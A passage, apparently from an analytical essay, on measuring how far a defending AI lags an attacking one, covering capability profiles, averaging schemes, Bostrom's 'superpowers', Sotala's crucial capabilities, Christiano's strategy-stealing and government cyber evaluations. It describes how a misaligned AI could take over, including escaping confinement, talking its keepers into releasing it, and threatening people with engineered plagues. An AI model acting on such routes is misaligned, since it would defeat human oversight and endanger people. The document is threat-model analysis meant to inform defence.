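| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, so no choice of positive weights could reverse their order. The weights still affect the distance. Reynolds offers an illustrative set based partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, with 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. On those weights GPT-4 would score 30 and GPT-5 would score 64, which widens the gap from 30 points to 34. That is a modest change, and an advocate of one number could fairly point to it. (Reynolds thinks equal weights are too lenient on systems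 that can't form lasting memories, but the illustrative weights give memory storage 7%, so they are more lenient still.)

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile along with the total, which they say "could be misleading". A system that scored 90% in total but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that the total would not show.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with people on ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory and executive functions (which include planning), and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Evaluators would give the same private tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell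 and colleagues didn't score any real systems, and the profiles they show are hypothetical. They found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. The gap in social cognition matters here because persuasion presumably draws on it.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities across domains. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, and cap the result at a limit such as 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those values across tasks. In a worked example with only two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in maths and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, giving an index of 1.50.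 Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above average in maths and 0.47 above in visual reasoning, giving an index of 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved more in visual reasoning, where its predecessor was weaker, than in maths.

The index can't replace the profile, since a model with the two scores swapped would have the same index. The cap also makes it harder to compare an attacker with a defender. Once both systems are more than three standard deviations above people in a domain, their capped scores are equal, however large the real gap between them.

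### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Averaging scores treats abilities as compensatory, meaning that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. But when a task needs every skill, abilities are non-compensatory. Suppose a task has two independent steps. One system succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while another succeeds at each half the time. Both average 50%, but the first system completes the whole task 9% of the time and the second system 25%.

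Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that covers both cases:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ penalise weak domains more. The formula becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at $p=-1$. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5's ten domain scores and got 58% for the ordinary average (one percentage point above the published total), 16% for the geometric mean and 0% for the harmonic mean.

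The 16% depends heavily on the number used in place of a zero score. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a score of 1% instead would have given about 39%. Fourati's preferred summary, which averages the results from $p=-1$ to $p=1$, gives 24%, but the choice of range is another judgement about how far strengths should offset weaknesses.

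### The four-axis index

A September 2026 version of the ECI comes closer to estimating a profile from data. It estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, and it includes people as test-takers, in tiers from the average person to committees of experts. A single scale can't fit both groups, because it puts the tests in the same order of difficulty for everyone. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

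The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ has roughly this form:

$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

The four $\theta$s are the test-taker's abilities, each $a$ is how much the benchmark draws on one of them, $d_b$ is its difficulty and $c_b$ is the score from guessing. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

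- Fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, from tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath
- Agentic capabilities, from long practical tasks such as software engineering
- Legacy question answering, from older tests that most models had nearly mastered

By late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human tier on the scientific axis, though this lead reflects broad recall more than the ability to do research. Human experts still led on fluid intelligence. People also led on the legacy axis, but nobody had run the tests that best define it on frontier models, so that entry provides little evidence about current systems.

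The four-axis index predicted held-out scores far better than a one-axis version, by about 1,000 points on a cross-validation measure with an uncertainty of 33. Some of that gain probably comes from the human tiers and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis is bound to predict poorly, so the gain is weaker evidence that comparing two AI models requires four axes.

The data were also sparse, with scores in only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six per test-taker. As a result, repeated runs of the fitting program found two different sets of axes, and the researchers had to add two assumptions. The first is that a higher human tier is at least as good as a lower one on every skill, wherever the order is obvious. The second is that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all ten runs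 found the same four axes, but runs with three axes still produced different sets.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on the agentic axis, and fit the scores equally well. The best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the six majority runs, but they hadn't in the other four. The frontier models' positions barely changed, which is reassuring for estimates of the lag between two of them.

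The formula is compensatory, because it adds the abilities together before comparing the total with the difficulty. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory version, which multiplies a separate curve for each ability, but its estimates never converged. A mixed version, which adds interactions between skills, worked only under heavy constraints and predicted less accurately. These results don't show that strengths offset weaknesses, because six scores per test-taker may be too few to reveal a skill that a task requires.

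### How long a profile can be

Advocates of one number have a good reply to all this. If a profile has enough entries, almost no system dominates any other, and "neither is ahead" becomes true of nearly every pair. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give the arithmetic. With $m$ unrelated criteria and no ties, the chance that one of two random options dominates the other is

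$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}$$

Positive correlation raises the chance. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is $2/(m+1)$. The last column below uses 0.68, the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories.

| Domains | Unrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 74% |
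| 4 | 13% | 40% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 33% |

With ten domains, two random models would usually be incomparable even at the higher correlation. Many of these cases would be trivial, such as when one model leads in nine domains and trails by a single point in the tenth. Treating small differences as ties would remove many of these cases, and measurement error is a separate reason to do so.

It is less clear how many entries the data justify. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks predicted held-out answers slightly better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse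 on another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. But some of those benchmarks conflict by design, since a model that refuses more harmful requests tends to refuse more harmless ones too. Cyber, science and planning probably conflict less.

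A profile is also of little use if it changes from one test to the next. Reynolds proposes retesting a system after a delay or without its usual tools, and checking whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same. A lag profile would need a stricter check, because it depends on the difference between two systems and includes the measurement errors of both.

These limits favour a profile with only a few domains. But leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero, which brings back the problem of weights.

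## The view that only decisive domains count

People who count only decisive domains give zero weight to any domain where a lead wouldn't let an attacker win. For example, writing better poetry than the defender's system doesn't help a misaligned system attack, unless it can turn that skill into one that does.

The Cold War offers a rough precedent for lagging safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggests that the United States may have been able to achieve a decisive military advantage between 1945, when it built the atomic bomb, and 1949, when the Soviet Union did, and perhaps for some time afterwards. Once the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, it could trail in many other technologies without much risk of conquest. Dairy equipment may have been one of these. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev doubted an American offer to share missile defences because the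 Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

In symbols, let $D$ be the set of decisive domains, $L_d$ the defender's lag in domain $d$, and $T_d$ the tolerable lag there, the largest at which the defender can still prevent a decisive defeat. The defender is safe if

$$L_d \le T_d \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

This rule can give a very different result from an average. The invented system in the last section was one month behind in maths, two in science and 12 in cyber, an average of five months. If cyber is the only decisive domain and its tolerable lag is three months, that system can't be relied on for defence. If the maths and cyber figures were swapped, the average would still be five months, but the system could be relied on.

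### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources would let it take complete control of the world. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to take control in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

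Bostrom argues that the danger of a given lag depends on how fast AI is improving. He looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, and found that the runner-up was between 1 and 60 months behind. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started, but if it took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at the same time.

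In between, a constant lag in time can produce a decisive gap in ability. Suppose the leading AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival stays six months behind. When the leader becomes superintelligent, the rival is still three months short of the point where its own progress would speed up.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

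Bostrom sees little use in a single score for very capable systems. If somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he argues, we would have no idea what it could actually do. He lists six strategically important tasks instead, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them:

| Superpower | Skills | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | Making itself more intelligent |
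| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting helpers, talking its keepers into releasing it, influencing states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stealing money and computing power, escaping confinement, seizing infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology | Creating weapons and surveillance systems |
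| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

Four of these correspond roughly to planning, persuasion, cyber and science. The other two, AI research and earning money, are missing from the four-domain profile, so anyone who treats the domains on Bostrom's list as the decisive ones would have to add them.

"Good enough" means much better than the opposition. For AI research, technology research and economic productivity, Bostrom requires a system to substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. That is a demanding standard for an attacker. The defender can deny the attacker one of these superpowers without matching it alone, because other AI systems and human experts count too.

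An AI might need superhuman ability in only one domain to carry out an attack. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins that assemble into a tiny machine, orders the DNA from a laboratory, and uses payment or deception to get somebody to mix the vials. The design work takes superhuman ability in technology research, but the persuasion and planning take only human-level skill.

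But Bostrom isn't sure that a system could have some of the superpowers for long without the others. Even an AI built only for engineering might need broad abilities to understand what its users wanted and to deal with unexpected faults. If it can't, an attacker far ahead in one decisive domain will usually be far ahead in the others, and the overall lag will be more informative than the decisive-domain view implies.

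The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes his suggestion that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. If Davis is right, that would help the defender, because an attacker's general superiority would do little harm unless it included the abilities that win conflicts.

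### Sotala's crucial capabilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) argues that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it could take over the world. An AI with only the abilities that a takeover requires would therefore be just as worrying, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and discusses three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter that the post summarises, Sotala argues that these capabilities could emerge in fairly narrow systems, long before superintelligence.

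Some critics dismiss fears of superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. Sotala replies that an AI needs to be superhuman only in the dimensions that matter for causing harm.

The level at which a crucial capability becomes dangerous depends on the defences against it. An AI's skill in biological warfare, for example, is a major risk only if it is high compared with the world's ability to stop an outbreak. Some attacks need no unusual skill, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. For Sotala's purposes, then, a defender needs to know both how far behind its AI is and how well its protections would hold.

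Sotala also thinks world domination is too high a bar. An AI that destroyed humanity and itself would not have achieved world domination, so it wouldn't have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Sotala therefore adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. Some defences could prevent a takeover without preventing such a catastrophe. Biological attack is probably the clearest example, because a pandemic could kill many people without putting the attacker in charge. A defender that wants to prevent catastrophe, not just a takeover, must therefore keep up in more domains.

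An AI might also attack when it will probably lose. In a simple model that Sotala takes from earlier work by Shulman, an AI attacks if

$$P\,U_{\text{success}} + (1-P)\,U_{\text{failure}} > U_{\text{cooperation}}$$

where $P$ is its chance of success and each $U$ is how much it values that outcome. If success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and continued cooperation 5, it attacks whenever its chance is above 5%. A defender that would win nine times out of ten hasn't deterred it. Competition makes this worse, because an AI that expects a rival to strike first has less to gain from waiting.

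### When defenders can copy the attacker

Bostrom and Sotala describe what an attacker could do with a lead. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to think that defenders with most of the world's resources would keep most of their influence.

Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If we divide the humans into 99 groups of equal size, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, there are 100 equal players. By symmetry, each can expect 1% of the influence over the future, so the humans together can expect 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

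The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to use it for. For example, if the misaligned AI makes money by investing well, an aligned AI can make the same investments and pay the profits to its owners. A majority can copy a minority in this way, but the reverse is not always possible, because some strategies rely on the majority's greater numbers.

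The argument assumes equal skill, so it doesn't directly cover a defender that is behind. A simple extension is to assume that each side's share of influence is proportional to its resources multiplied by its effectiveness. An AI with 1% of the resources that was ten times as effective as the humans would then get about 9% of the influence, and it would need to be 99 times as effective to get half. On this model, defenders with most of the resources can be much less capable and still keep most of the influence. But an attack that disables a country's defences could give the attacker everything, in which case proportional shares are the wrong model.

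Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but considers it a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll under a forum post, 23 readers gave a probability that it is good enough. The median was 28%, and only four readers went above 50%. Respondents to such a poll aren't a representative sample of experts.

### Eleven ways copying could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several come from differences in what the two sides want, and keeping up in a domain would do little to prevent them. An AI that is willing to see the world destroyed can make threats or take risks that its opponents can't copy. An AI that cares only about the long run can save while humans spend. If the humans put a tenth of their resources into influencing the future and the AI puts in everything, the AI's share of the influence rises from 1% to about 10%. The list also includes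 value drift between human generations and the possibility that we live in a simulation, neither of which has much to do with lag.

In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith gave a more extreme example of a disadvantage that comes from values. He described "locusts" that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A defender who wanted to use the galaxy wouldn't do that, so it could lose the race even if it equaled them in every skill.

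Other failures do depend on unequal ability. The one Christiano considers most important is that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to align it, and so have no comparable system of their own. It may also be easier to build effective institutions around some values than others. AIs with simple, explicit values might cooperate more easily than humans do, so one misaligned coalition could face 99 disorganised groups. Bostrom's six superpowers don't include institution-building or coordination, though two of them, strategizing and social manipulation, would help with both.

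Humans are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten them with an engineered plague that wouldn't affect its own hardware. An equally skilled defender could make the same plague but couldn't use it to threaten a machine. Equal skill in biology would help only if the defender could use it to develop vaccines, detection and other protection.

Two of the eleven failures involve persuasion. In the first, an aligned AI is vulnerable because it takes its direction from people. If its purpose is to do whatever Paul wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without defeating the AI. The misaligned system may have no such person to influence. As a defence, Christiano proposes that people stop talking to others except in tightly controlled conditions, but he accepts that they may be unwilling to do so.

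The other failure is that some ideas may be more persuasive than others. It might be easier to persuade people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to adopt subtler values. People with the simpler message can then gain influence by persuasion in a way that equally skilled people with a subtler message can't copy. Christiano thinks this asymmetry matters more than the vulnerability of the people an AI serves, because it could do harm before AI becomes very powerful.

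### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with pointing out the problem of asymmetric persuasion, raised several other objections in the comments. One was that a misaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that the defenders can't observe or understand, and so can't copy. Christiano replied that the defenders don't need to observe the strategy, because the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the attacker had used to find it.

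Dai asked how it could do that. A misaligned AI plans directly for its long-term goal, whereas Christiano's aligned AI follows its user's short-term preferences, and the user may not know what to ask for. Christiano answered that these preferences needn't be narrow. He meant instructions more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company". If other systems were gathering resources that the user expected to be more useful, the user would prefer that the AI gather them too.

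Dai wasn't satisfied and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. A human player may know that the program is taking better positions and still be unable to respond except by handing every move to a program that optimizes only for winning. Christiano had already said he probably wouldn't have time to continue, and that part of the exchange ended there.

The chess example seems the strongest of these objections because it applies even when the two AIs are equally good. If people must understand or approve each important decision, the defending team of people and AI may plan more slowly or less well than its AI could alone. A lag measured between two models would then understate how far behind the defenders are. Giving the AI more freedom would reduce the team's disadvantage, but people would want to do that only if they already trusted the AI.

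### Three claims about parity

The idea that defenders need to keep up only in decisive domains can mean three things: that a defender could be safe despite lagging elsewhere, that parity in the decisive domains is enough for safety, or that less than parity is enough even there. If less than parity is enough, so is parity, provided that more ability never hurts the defender. But someone could believe that lags elsewhere are harmless and still think that parity in cyber wouldn't protect the defender from a surprise attack.

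Lags in other domains are harmless only if the list of decisive domains is complete and an attacker cannot use a lead outside the list to gain one inside it. AI research is the obvious problem, since better research could produce an AI that is better at hacking. The simplest response is to count AI research as decisive.

Parity is sufficient only if defence succeeds when both sides are equally skilled. That requires the attacker to have no large advantage from striking first, owning more computing power, or being harder to hurt. The claim that parity is sufficient looks weakest for persuasion, for the reasons Christiano gives. It is more plausible for cyber if an equally skilled defender can examine its own software before the attacker does and install the repairs in time.

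For less than parity to be enough, the defender needs some other advantage, and the advantage must be large enough to make up for the lag. Resources are one candidate. Another is protection that doesn't depend on having the cleverest AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario about rapid AI progress, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates what several measures together could do against airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people at once that they need to quarantine might cut it threefold, and strengthening the respiratory immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction is

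$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

Researchers usually estimate that each measles case infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, and an outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1. These are rough guesses, and they multiply only if the measures work independently and nearly everyone adopts them. An attacker could also look for a disease that spreads in some other way. Still, such measures would protect people from many airborne diseases without requiring the defender's AI to match the attacker's skill in biology.

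The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy applies similar reasoning to countries in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. It argues that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's, even if America reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week earlier. That condition matters because the institute also warns that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research. China also has an army and nuclear weapons, so a defender with fewer other protections might not be safe with slightly weaker AI.

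### The attacker chooses the domain

An attacker can look for the decisive domain where a defender is weakest, so the defender has to keep up in all of them. The programs that beat KataGo at Go won by looking for its weaknesses. However, a lead in one domain may or may not be enough to win.

One answer is that the defender can close some domains to the attacker. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant worried that an AI that was superhuman only at trading shares could gather trillions of dollars and use the money to gain other kinds of power. Another replied that people would shut the stock markets, or require trading in person and on paper, before letting a single trader own that much. This would work only if people noticed in time and could live without electronic trading. Closing off persuasion would be far more disruptive, because it would mean cutting people off from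 one another.

Christiano answers that a majority doesn't have to match the attacker, because it can stop a minority from doing something bad. For instance, shutting down the computers that a hostile AI runs on would work whether the AI was better at hacking or at biology. But the defenders would have to find the computers, agree to act, and be the majority. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that they would be the majority. Shah was mostly worried about cases where people deploy AI without having solved alignment, and expected misaligned systems to hold most of the resources in those cases.

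### The list may be incomplete

Sotala says there are other crucial capabilities, including some nobody knows about yet. Bostrom's and Sotala's lists clearly share only hacking and social manipulation, although biological warfare would fall under technology research. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) presents its list of dangerous capabilities as provisional, and expects that further analysis may remove some and add others.

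Published discussions already suggest other domains that could be added. One is coordination, which appears in Christiano's failure cases. Another comes from *Superintelligence 8*, where a participant suggested that humans became dominant because they got better at storing and passing on knowledge. If so, an AI that was exceptionally good at sharing what it learned with its copies might gain a great deal of power without leading on any familiar test.

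Defenders of the view can reply that their list of decisive domains can be imperfect as long as they have a reasonable way to improve it. The Carnegie Endowment would include a capability only if there is a plausible account of how it could cause harm. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out to examine possible routes to world domination one at a time and assess how plausible each one is and how close the technology is to ready. These methods can rule out weak candidates and add known ones, but they can't find a route that nobody has imagined.

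A reader of Sotala's post suggested a different response, making civilisation less vulnerable in general. Work against pandemics, for example, would help whether the threat came from an AI, a terrorist or nature. When asked separately what could be done against AIs with a major strategic advantage, Sotala assumed that useful measures exist but thought it hard to say which, because so much depends on how society and the technology develop.

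Uncertainty about the list is also a reason to keep the overall lag small. Scores on different kinds of tests mostly rise together, so a defender that is close to the attacker in most known domains is more likely to be close in one nobody has thought to measure.

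## Do measured lags differ between domains?

A lag profile is worth reporting only if lags differ between domains. Anyone who counts only decisive domains needs a separate lag for each of them. Testers have measured lags directly in cyber operations, coding and mathematics, but much less in other domains.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five domains and put the model eight months behind overall. DeepSeek's own tests, however, put it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. Most of the disagreement seems to come from which tests each side counted. A mistake in running the model probably doesn't explain it, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

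These are the percentages that four models scored on CAISI's tests:

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
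| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

The cyber test has 285 difficult security puzzles. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of them and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate its score on the full set, so the 32% score is partly a prediction.

The gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 varies widely by domain. The two are almost level in maths and five or six points apart in science, but 39 points apart in cyber and 33 or 34 apart on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's model is never more than seven points from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model with a similar overall score, and the two tie in cyber. If DeepSeek's model were unusually weak at cyber for its general level, it should have scored below GPT-5.4 mini there. Much of the unevenness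 therefore seems to come from the tests, some of which separate strong models from weaker ones far better than others do. This fits the view that one number is nearly enough to describe a model's lag.

FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad problems, separates models poorly even though no model scores close to 100%. GPT-5.5's odds of success on PortBench are about 4.5 times DeepSeek's. With the same advantage on FrontierScience, GPT-5.5 would have scored 93%, but it scored 79%. DeepSeek may really be closer to the frontier in science. But GPT-5.4 mini did equally well on this test, and flawed questions or unreliable marking could also keep the best models' scores down.

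All these differences are gaps, and CAISI didn't publish a lag for each domain. Measuring those lags would require scores from a series of older models on each test. The table gives only a lower limit on the lag, and only for some domains. Opus 4.6 had already passed DeepSeek's level in cyber, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so DeepSeek was at least two months behind on those tests. On FrontierScience, Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek, so the comparison gives no lower limit.

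### Tests near their ceiling

The maths results are the least informative, because every score is 90% or more. Under the one-parameter model that CAISI uses, the rate at which a model's chance of success $p$ rises with its ability $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.029 when $p$ is 97%. An improvement that lifts a score from 50% to 60% would lift a 97% score only to 98%. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. The difference between DeepSeek's 97% and GPT-5.5's 100% is about one problem.

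Small choices about how a test is run can affect scores more than the choice of model. When CAISI evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On SMT, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead in cyber and software.

A lag calculated from such a test depends almost entirely on the rule for ties. Suppose the leader reached 97% a year ago and the trailing system reaches it today. Counting from the date the leader first reached 97% gives a lag of one year. Epoch AI's rule, which treats a near-tie as catching up, gives a lag of zero, even if the leader can now solve far harder problems. Near-equal scores on school competition maths are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek had caught up in mathematics.

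CAISI weighted its five domains equally, but every model scored close to full marks in maths. The maths results therefore do little to separate the models, and DeepSeek's eight-month lag must come mostly from the other four domains.

### GLM-5.2 and the length of the task

In June 2026, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it about six months behind, and with Opus 4.6 in cyber, which puts it four months behind. Since cyber is part of the overall score, the model's lag in the other domains may be slightly more than six months.

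The two-month difference is uncertain because the match in cyber is only approximate. Opus 4.6 scored 46% on the security puzzles in the spring, and GLM-5.2 scored 39%. The six-month figure is also hard to reconcile with the eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outside cyber, the two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on every test they shared, yet CAISI matched DeepSeek's model to one from August 2025 and Z.ai's to one from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was better at cyber, which explains some of this. But CAISI had also added a cyber test called ExploitBench, and its published results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest tests. The different mix of tests could account for part of the apparent progress.

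In software, GLM-5.2's measured lag depends on who chose the test. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's result would put GLM-5.2 more than four months behind at rewriting software tools, and possibly further behind than it is in cyber.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models' cyber abilities since 2023, also measured GLM-5.2, but with different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of result. The first comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, at four levels from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level, a lag of four months, which agrees with CAISI's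 result.

The other result comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI gives most detail on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

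DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks but more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had come out seven months earlier and wasn't at the cyber frontier even then.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. If planning is the cause, the extra months of lag on the ranges may belong partly under planning in the profile. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark connects the result with a common industry view that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. If that is right, lags should be longer on long tasks in most domains, but AISI tested only cyber and warns against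 drawing conclusions about anything else.

AISI's results also help explain why DeepSeek's model scored 39 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's security puzzles. The jumps in cyber ability with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, were among the largest AISI had ever seen, so DeepSeek was a few months behind a frontier that had just advanced sharply.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it seems to be the clearest case of a model that is close to the frontier in general and far from it in cyber. On a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Raschka put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. In tests that the two government institutes ran together, it did much worse than the leading American models:

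| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and a full exploit is the most severe outcome. The last row is the simulated attack on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as significantly below the most recent frontier models on both.

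The zero exaggerates the difference, because a test that a model fails completely is as uninformative as one it passes completely. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both produced no full exploits, although Kimi K3 was better on every other measure. The average on the simulated network also hides a success. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models completed it in six or seven. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. (The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attempts would probably succeed less often.)

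Neither institute published Kimi K3's cyber lag in months, but their scores allow a rough estimate. In CAISI's earlier evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%, so closed models had passed Kimi K3's level by April. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to February's Opus 4.6. If these comparisons carry over, the frontier reached Kimi K3's level between February and April, three to six months before Moonshot was due to publish the weights in late July. Kimi K3's cyber lag was therefore between about one and nearly two times its general lag. The gap in cyber is very large mainly because the leading models had improved so quickly.

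The range is wide partly because there is little evidence. Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate is based on ExploitBench alone, and ExploitBench results vary between evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, where the stated standard error was below one point.

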